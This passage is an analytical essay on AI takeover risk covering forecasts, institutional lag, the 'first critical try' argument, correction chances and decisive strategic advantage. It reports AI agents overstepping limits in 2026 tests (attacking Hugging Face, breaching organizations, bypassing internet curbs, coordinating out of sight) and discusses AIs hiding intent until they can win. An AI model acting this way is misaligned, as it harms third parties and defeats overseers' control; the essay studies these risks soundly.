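Part of the disagreement is about definitions. AI could replace researchers in one field long before it outperformed lawyers, managers and teachers. But automating all white-collar work is about as demanding as the institute's definition, and Lifland and colleagues think there is a substantial chance that this will happen more than twenty years before the experts' median date. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree that such AI exists before 2100 was 80 percent, so their conditional dates leave out a fair amount of their probability.

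Neither end of this range is secure. The institute surveyed its panel months before METR's report, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures forecasts have moved a lot in a short time. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave even odds to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November the whole team expected one in 2027. They said METR's report was their biggest single reason, but the report's most important evidence is not public.

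Some people who share the team's worries disagree with its dates. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it would fail if the crucial events came later. Mother Jones found that most people who fear an AI takeover expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

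Some of the 2027 forecasts don't assume any further acceleration, so doubting a singularity isn't enough reason to dismiss them. Lifland and colleagues made a straight-line projection of the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, and still got a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another projection, based on engineers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028. But both methods assume that the recent fast pace will continue, and it could slow, as world population growth did.

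The forecast for all white-collar work depends more on acceleration. To automate all of it before 2028, AI would have to go from replacing AI researchers to replacing all other white-collar workers within months. The team's model allows for this because each advance in automation speeds up the next. Another of the team's sources, a toy model by Tom Davidson, puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if software improvements alone cause a singularity. Someone persuaded by Thorstad should discount these forecasts heavily and the straight-line ones much less.

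The choice of forecast also matters more than the rate of return in the earlier example. If a donor thinks there is an even chance that AI capable of a takeover arrives within a year, a fund saved for that year has an expected value of about 53 percent of what it is worth today. Suppose a second donor combines the expert panel's two medians, which gives about a 40 percent chance that such AI arrives by 2050. A fund invested until then would grow 3.2-fold, and its expected value would be about 1.9 times what it is worth today. The first donor should spend now and the second has a good reason to wait, even if they agree completely about the singularity.

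### How long institutions take

People have to begin some precautions years before they need them. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will therefore apply to the first group more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to the second more than seven years after it. In Illinois, audit requirements for AI developers begin in 2028.

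The European duties give an idea of how long a complicated law can take, although they mainly concern uses such as recruitment and medical devices and so wouldn't stop an AI takeover. A law that needed six and a half years and had to be working by October 2032, the later Metaculus date, would have had to start in the spring of 2026. This calculation doesn't assume that AI will accelerate or ever go far beyond the human level. With a deadline of 2047, lawmakers could wait until about 2040.

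In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He contrasted their speed with that of AI, which he said had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. He later concluded that companies should set common standards voluntarily while governments work on laws, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

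Voluntary measures can be quicker than laws. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and had begun working with them by the end of November. But promises made quickly can be weak. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. A law could require such access, but someone would need to start writing it well before it was needed.

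### The proposal to gain a year or two

The promise about evaluators is the first of three steps in the proposal to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei wants companies to improve capabilities more slowly, not to stop training models. He says that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

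He gives two reasons for proposing this now. First, he says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

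The first reason clearly assumes that progress will accelerate. The second partly does, because Amodei bases the 6 to 12 months on the rising rate of progress. But the damage he describes would be far less severe than an existential catastrophe, and it would come from systems not very different from today's. If progress continued at its recent pace without accelerating, the same danger might arrive somewhat later.

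The case for extra time also depends on how people would use it. Amodei thinks the pause that others called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying the risks with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. His reasoning follows Ord's argument about nearsightedness and implies that the time for this research has come. It addresses Thorstad's worry about irrelevant research only if dangerous systems turn out to resemble current ones.

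The proposal depends more on short timelines than on a singularity. Accelerating progress would make the extra year harder to gain. Suppose critical capabilities are two years away at today's pace, and companies agree to work at half the speed they otherwise would. This gains two years if the pace would otherwise have stayed constant, but only about eight months if it would have doubled every year. A person who doubts a singularity can therefore expect the same restraint to gain more time, though they have less to fear without it.

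Amodei's later proposal does depend on AI speeding up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that includes a speed limit on "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Under the limit, companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

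If AI contributes little to research, such a rule would barely slow progress. Even the AI Futures Project, which thinks AI contributes a lot, expects modest effects. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland predicts that if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

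These are much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland thinks even that would be too little, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He wants many years of slowdown and an international agreement to make them possible. His estimate rests partly on the expectation of superintelligence, so doubts about a singularity weaken it. A reader who expects AI to level off near human ability would still see an alignment problem, but a smaller one, and could accept Amodei's year or two as a serious contribution.

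Reaching any agreement will also take time. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back.

The reason to have every safeguard ready before the first human-level system runs is that a singularity would produce a vastly superhuman one within days or months. Without a singularity, that reason no longer holds, and some work could wait until human-level systems exist, including much of the research on controlling AI far beyond humans. Laws, access for evaluators and international agreements can't safely wait that long if human-level AI might arrive within ten years and would already be dangerous. Someone who accepts the expert panel's dates can postpone much more, but because of the panel's forecast of when AI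 will arrive, not Thorstad's argument about how it grows afterwards.

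## How many chances there are to correct mistakes

Extra time before dangerous AI arrives is worth more if people can make mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them. Aviation became safe this way, as investigators worked out why each aeroplane had crashed. Some people who write about AI risk think we couldn't learn from the most important mistake in the same way. They call the first time an AI able to overpower humanity is running the "first critical try", and they think the AI's goals must already be good enough at that point because nobody could undo a takeover.

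Two arguments support the view that so much depends on how many chances there are to correct mistakes. One relies on explosive growth. The other is meant to hold at any rate of growth, so doubts about a singularity weaken it much less.

### Too fast to respond

The forum essay *Foom & Doom 1* sketches the explosive version without endorsing all of it. In this scenario, AI goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, in a world much like today's that hasn't prepared for it.

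CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses "jailbreaks" to illustrate what people would lose in a fast takeoff. A jailbreak is a way to trick a language model into breaking its rules. When someone finds one now, developers can fix it in the next version. If a system might become too powerful to modify before the next version was ready, developers might have to find every weakness before releasing it.

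Whether people can correct mistakes in time depends on how long AI takes to go from harmless to overpowering, and on how long they need to find and fix a fault. If a fix takes three months, people could make forty in ten years but couldn't finish one in two weeks. Thorstad's objections make a two-week transition much less plausible, but a bounded acceleration could still use up much of the available time. Eth and Davidson warn that safeguards could quickly become inadequate even if AI software improves without any sudden jump.

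### A test that nobody can run in advance

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the other argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. They explain the part about the first critical try in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's online supplement. "Before" is the time when AI can't kill everyone or resist correction, and "after" is when it can. The argument has five steps.

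1. People can safely test only AI that can't overpower them.
2. Such AI has no real opportunity to take over, and doesn't correctly believe that it has one.
3. AI that can overpower people does have the opportunity, and can recognize it.
4. Until that AI is running, people can only predict from theory whether their safety methods will work on it.
5. If they are wrong, they won't be able to correct the mistake.

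Suppose someone wants to make their co-worker Bob dictator of a country, and tests him by letting him play dictator of a town. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job, so the test can't show what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could study an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity to take over, but they would need a theory of how its mind works and how it changes as it becomes more capable. They could trick an AI into believing it had such an opportunity, but this would only show how AI behaves when it is weak enough to fall for the trick. Or they could have several superintelligences police one another, but that plan would have to work the first time.

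A theory can pass many tests and still fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicted almost every motion people could measure, apart from small anomalies such as a drift in Mercury's orbit. But engineers who relied on it to send a spacecraft to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have failed. Steven Adler's review of the book gives a real example, the Mars Polar Lander. Its builders could only approximate the Martian atmosphere in their tests, and they seem to have lost the probe because they didn't perfectly anticipate the conditions there.

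In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say an intelligence explosion is "decently likely" but that their conclusion doesn't depend on one. Their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, and they write that "it doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly".

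Yudkowsky and Soares think that how fast AI improves affects how early people have to act. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one more, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one, so a little extra uranium can determine which happens. Intelligence may have similar thresholds. In its large-scale anatomy, a human brain is mostly a chimpanzee brain made three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. Because nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are, Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be reckless to wait until AI is slightly better than people at everything.

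A reader can therefore reject the singularity and still accept all five steps, as long as AI could overpower humanity in some slower way. Even with only one try, humanity could succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed the first time if they have robust tools and strong theories. They are pessimistic because AI researchers have neither. Slower growth would give researchers more time to develop both, so speed affects the chance of success more than it affects the number of tries.

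### Whether gradual progress offers more than one try

*Arguments about fast takeoff* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles within some four-year period before it doubles within any one-year period. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff could mean growth several times faster than today's. Christiano expected weaker AI to have radically transformed the world before anyone built a powerful general system. His longer essay, *Takeoff speeds*, has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If weaker systems are already very useful, AI changes the world sooner, and people gain experience with it before it can overpower them.

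In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could learn something from experiments and failures before then.

Clara Collier made a similar objection in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book for Asterisk. She says most people working on the problem expect future AI to have enough in common with existing systems for today's research to be useful. She thinks that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Yudkowsky had told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. She disagreed because she couldn't see why disaster would be certain without a radical break.

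Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have detected late. Everything engineers know from earlier spacecraft is relevant, but they have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Present AI research could likewise be relevant but insufficient. If a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI that can succeed. That AI might also be the first to put much effort into plotting against people, because plotting isn't useful to a system that can't win.

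Harms and Collier partly disagree about what counts as a try. Harms is right that a rehearsal isn't the real event. But Collier's objection relies only on the idea that rehearsals can improve the odds, and Harms agrees that they can.

Harms and Collier also disagree about the book's fictional takeover, in which an AI called Sable escapes its developers. Harms points out that the story has no intelligence explosion until after the AI controls the planet. Collier conceded in the comments that she had described the book's assumptions too strongly, but she still thought the story relied on a sudden break, since Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and forms a plan that no earlier model could have carried out. Another commenter replied that earlier versions had probably had similar thoughts but couldn't act on them. Collier answered that if Sable only does more of what existing models do,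 studying those models should help people contain it, and if it does something new, the story does need a break. This is a good objection to the claim that every safety method will fail. It is weaker against the claim that many could, because a method that contains existing models could still fail against a more capable one that does nothing new.

More importantly, Collier argues that no fixed level of intelligence enables an AI to take over the world, because the outcome also depends on how people respond and what other AI they have to help them. She expects a wide range of ability where AI outperforms human experts but still can't take over alone, partly because some of the necessary science requires slow experiments. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a forum post, also questions whether there is one threshold beyond which everything is lost. It criticizes the book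 for describing accidents in reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked.

A comment quoted alongside the non-review suggests how people might get a warning in this middle range. An AI with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful AI to come later. People would have a 90 percent chance of surviving to learn from the attempt, compared with 5 percent if the AI waited until its chance of success was 95 percent. Gradual progress makes a failed attempt possible, but whether one happens also depends on how long the AI is willing to wait. The commenter adds that an AI that can confidently take over is still in a new situation, even if there were earlier warnings.

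### Help from weaker AI

Gradual progress could also produce AI systems that help people correct mistakes. MacAskill, another critic of the book, expects as his best guess that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one. He puts the chance of a much larger explosion at 10 to 20 percent. But in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described the risk of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high" and gave a range of 1 to 40 percent as an example. He asked how anyone can be confident that all the work people might do will be insufficient, including work done with help from roughly human-level AI and in extra time gained by restraining such systems or making deals with them.

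MacAskill recommends many measures that each help a little. If the risk is 20 percent and each of ten independent measures removes a tenth of what remains, the risk falls to about 7 percent. One commenter objected that such measures wouldn't bring the risk down to a comfortable 0.1 percent, and on these invented figures that would take about fifty of them. The commenter also reversed MacAskill's question, asking how anyone can be confident that the work will be sufficient. MacAskill doesn't need that confidence, because he is rejecting the claim that only a worldwide halt would make a meaningful difference, and a drop from 20 percent to 7 percent would be meaningful.

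One of his main arguments is that developers can test AI in a wide variety of environments. In a copy of the same discussion on another forum, a commenter replies that they can't test it in the ones that matter. AI helpers don't remove this difficulty, because a safety method they suggest still has to work on stronger AI than anyone has tested. But they could help people learn more from each failure, and slower growth would leave more time in which AI is good enough to help but not powerful enough to take over.

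### Checkpoints for intervention

In a more optimistic argument, the chances to correct mistakes are decisions rather than experiments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs this argument from the popular press. According to the argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at each of these checkpoints.

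Several critics of AI risk have argued that a catastrophe could be avoided. The psychologist Steven Pinker says people can deal with a doomsday computer by not building one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to preserve humanity. In 2016, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he had become worried about existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

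Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself to many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. They think deciding not to build it is more promising, but this works only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, tools for interpreting AI can mislead, and companies profit from going ahead. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

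The criticism of the later checkpoints depends heavily on how capable the AI is. Swoboda and colleagues use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. If growth is slower and the first dangerous systems are only somewhat better than people, those systems might still need human technicians, or leave traces when they copy themselves. Doubts about a singularity therefore give us reason to expect more from the later checkpoints. They give us less reason to expect that developers will decide against building such AI, because competitors have a reason to keep going however fast AI improves.

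### What a real chance to correct requires

A failure gives people a real chance to correct a mistake only if they notice the failure, they understand its cause, the remedy also works on stronger systems, and someone has the power and the incentive to apply it.

Slower growth gives people longer to notice failures in systems already in use. But a danger that grows gradually may stop attracting attention. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that when AI tries a little harder to escape than last time, it won't be news. More time with weaker systems also won't help people notice a tendency that appears only when AI is strong enough to benefit from it.

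Finding the cause of a failure is harder than noticing it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced it to a wire that had probably been damaged, near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA later sent seven missions to land on the moon, and six succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Collier thinks such techniques have worked reasonably well, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and was almost never openly hostile. Harms denies that anyone has solved alignment for existing models.

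A low failure rate may be good enough when the failure is a chatbot being rude, but not when it is an attempted takeover. If 700 million users each had one conversation a week and one conversation in a million went wrong, there would still be 700 failures a week. More time would help researchers find the causes of these failures, provided their understanding improves faster than AI systems become more complicated.

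If growth is slower, each new system may resemble the previous one more closely, so a remedy has to keep working across a smaller change at each step. But small steps can still add up to a large change, and people have to take the final step, from AI that can't overpower them to AI that can, without having tested it.

Time also allows governments to pass laws, but it doesn't create support for them, and in gradual disempowerment, competition can discourage correction for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares point to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Some experts had warned before COVID that a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic, and afterwards researchers couldn't rule out that one had. As of August 2025, research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted worldwide. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recommended limited rules while people find out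 whether there is enough evidence for stronger ones. His approach works only if that evidence arrives in time to act on it.

An invented model shows how much extra time can help. Suppose AI needs two more years of progress, at today's pace, before a failure would be final. Each round of correction takes three months, and each of the four conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding. A round then has a 41 percent chance of succeeding (0.8⁴), and one success is enough. In the third column of the table, each round succeeds or fails independently. In the fourth, there is an 80 percent chance that remedies always carry over to stronger systems and a 20 percent chance that they never do.

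| Pace of progress | Rounds of correction | Success if each round is a fresh chance | Success if remedies always or never carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 16 | over 99.9 percent | 80 percent |
| Today's | 8 | about 99 percent | 80 percent |
| Four times today's | 2 | 65 percent | 61 percent |
| Ten times today's | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing from ten times today's pace to today's pace makes an enormous difference in both columns. Slowing down further hardly helps in the last column, because no number of rounds can make up for methods that don't work on stronger AI. Thorstad's objections are a reason to expect one of the higher rows. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the chance that present methods will work on stronger AI is far below 80 percent, and the growth-rate objection doesn't show that they are wrong.

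### The failures of 2026

In 2026, AI companies had several failures serious enough to interrupt their work. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Schmidt had asked whether people wouldn't notice. People did notice this attack, but OpenAI took nine days from its start to identify its own agents as the probable source.

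METR also investigated, and its August 2026 report on the agents' behaviour and collaboration describes a large failure of supervision. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a place nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest incident happened in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

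In response, Anthropic halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Swoboda and colleagues had doubted that AI companies would act responsibly when the stakes were highest, since none had joined the pause in 2023. The 2026 pauses are some evidence that this was too pessimistic, but they were short and came just after the companies' own failures.

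The next failure came on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

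OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This checkpoint clearly worked, since the company found the fault before release and gave up the product because of it.

The record on understanding why these failures happened is weaker. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why their training produced agents that would attack another company to do so. The September failure was different enough that it may have had another cause, but it shows that the summer's fixes weren't enough to keep agents within their limits.

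There is also some evidence about whether safety improves as models do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The newer model may have been more willing to attack or better at it, but the figures don't show which. Either way, it was the more dangerous of the two without its safeguards.

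The July incident also gives an idea of how long correction takes. OpenAI needed nine days to identify its agents, and the detailed reports appeared on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve others would have covered the nine days but not the 46. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November would have covered both. Outside evaluators might shorten these delays if companies let them see enough.

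AI companies still decide for themselves whether to correct most failures. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

None of this tests the last step in Yudkowsky and Soares' argument. The agents of 2026 caused harm, but nobody has shown that they could have overpowered humanity or that they were trying to. People had time to investigate the failures because they were still in control afterward. They can also only record the failures they notice, so even a long record of successful corrections could leave out an AI that behaved well because it had no chance of winning.

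## Whether one AI system or one group could take over

An AI system could take over only if it defeated everyone who resisted it, including people with powerful AI of their own. Bostrom thought a system could do this if it improved fast enough to get far ahead of all its rivals. Other arguments that a takeover is possible don't assume such fast improvement, but most of them describe a takeover by many AI systems or a small group of people.

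### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group, summarizes Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. In some of the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in less time than that, the leading project finishes this transition before any other project starts it. The leader then has no opponent of similar ability and could use its advantage to form a singleton.

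Suppose the second project is six months behind. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence for almost half a year before its rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the second project begins its own takeoff when the leader is only a twentieth of the way through, and others will probably join them. Takeoffs of about a year are harder to judge. Bostrom pointed out that if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts slightly later can be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

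The gap also depends on how quickly ideas spread and on what governments do. Bostrom expected that large powers might monitor AI projects or take control of them if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. They would have much more opportunity to do this if the takeoff lasted several years rather than several days, so slower growth makes a state a more likely winner than a company.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. That agency could be a democratic world republic; it doesn't have to be an AI system or a dictatorship. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into nation states and international organizations.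 Doubts about how fast AI will grow don't affect that reason, but they do affect the much more specific claim that one AI system will reach that position first and alone.

### How much a lead is worth

To see how the speed of growth affects a lead, suppose two AI projects follow the same path and the second is always *L* months behind. If capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. With a four-month lag and four-month doublings, the leader stays twice as capable however long the growth continues.

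Under hyperbolic growth, the same lag gives the leader a growing advantage. For example, if the leader's capability is proportional to 1/(18 − *t*), where *t* is the number of months since the leader started, that capability becomes infinite at month 18. The ratio of the leader's capability to that of a follower *L* months behind is then (18 − *t* + *L*)/(18 − *t*).

A bounded burst falls between the two. Suppose capability doubles every month for six months, with almost no growth before or after. The table shows how large an advantage a four-month lead gives in each case.

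| Growth pattern | Months since the leader's growth began | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every four months | Any time after month 4 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic, infinite at month 18 | 6 | 1.3 |
| | 14 | 2 |
| | 17 | 5 |
| | 17.9 | 41 |
| Burst of six monthly doublings | 4 to 6 | 16 |
| | 8 | 4 |
| | 10 | 1 |

Bostrom's own formula is slightly more complicated but gives similar results, with ratios of about 5.4 at month 17 and 44 at month 17.9. Nearly all of the leader's advantage appears in the final weeks, the part of the curve that Thorstad's objections make least credible. Without those weeks, a four-month lead gives a smaller advantage in a hyperbolic takeoff than in the burst.

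The burst gives the leader a large but temporary advantage. The leader is at least eight times as capable as its rival from month 3 to month 7, but the rival has caught up by month 10. A leader that wanted to take over would have to do so while it was ahead, or use that time to stop others from catching up. If the burst lasted only two months, the leader would never be more than four times as capable as its rival.

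### Turning a lead into power

These ratios compare the leader with a single rival. Ten rivals, each a sixteenth as capable as the leader, would together have five eighths of its capability if capabilities could be added together. They might also have the support of existing governments, armies and factories.

Christiano raised a similar objection in a section he contributed to Grace's guide. A small group with a better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and usually gains more by selling the technology than by keeping it secret. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought unlikely. Even then, its output would be $10 trillion, a modest fraction of the world's. With a thousandfold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's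 armed forces. A project that started with a budget of $100 billion, however, would need to become only a hundred times as productive to reach the same $10 trillion.

One commenter replied that a project wouldn't need most of the world economy if it controlled the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or if it could steal wealth faster than others produced it. Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to production than to war. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to get away with stealing everyone else's. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. This would have to happen quickly and surprise others, which slower growth makes less likely.

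A small force with better technology sometimes wins. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions after arriving with a few hundred Spaniards. Disease helped them, as did many local allies who wanted to be rid of their rulers. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, wrote in the discussion of Grace's guide that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge. Such an AI might need only a modest lead in capability, but people would have to trust it with a lot of power.

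The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it didn't take over the world, though it may not have been able to. A commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

Americans may also have been unwilling to try. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. Another commenter illustrated this with a gamble in which a country has equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed. Most governments would refuse, but an AI that cared only about the average payoff might accept. This part of the argument depends on what AI would want, so Thorstad's doubts about AI motives apply even if one system is far ahead.

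### A lead in a slower takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win without an intelligence explosion. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could take over if it chose.

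He started from military history, arguing that at several points in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If technology moved 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same advantage as those 30 years.

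A project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. If it keeps its own discoveries secret, it can use them along with everything others publish. The rest of the world may know more in total, but no single rival can use as much. Kokotajlo thought such secrecy was realistic because a company would have to keep it up for only a few years, and investors already fund AI companies that lose money for that long. England, by contrast, had to guard a whole economy for decades when it tried to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad.

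Kokotajlo imagined a one-year lead that shrinks to six months midway through takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. They would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

He later found a more serious mistake himself and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and its closest rival discovers 50 a year, the rival needs two years to catch up. If AI then makes everyone ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about ten weeks ahead. The leader would need 1,000 to stay two years ahead.

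The leader could build up that many if most of its progress came from its own secret research. But if most came from public discoveries, its rivals would speed up almost as much as it did. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo didn't abandon the idea completely. In the discussion of the review, a commenter suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as AI research, because they depend on people. Kokotajlo agreed that this probably makes a decisive advantage more likely than it was in the past, but he wasn't sure it was enough to offset the shrinking lead. He also thought that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably win.

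Kokotajlo imagines that company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhand methods, so it wouldn't have to fight a war against the United States. He usually imagines this happening after AI systems have taken over the company itself. Christiano accepted that a major power could get far enough ahead of others to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

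With the mistake corrected, a long lead is easier to imagine for a powerful state than for a company, because a state can pay for a large share of the world's research and keep it secret. An AI system would win only if the state or company had already lost control of it. Kokotajlo doesn't show how that would happen in his argument about leads.

### How close the competitors are

Epoch AI estimated that in 2026 the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading models. It also counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks.

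At the rate in these figures, the lead would change hands about 15 times during a two-year takeoff, but a takeoff lasting days would probably end before the lead changed again. Close competition is therefore strong evidence against a takeover by one system only if growth is fairly slow.

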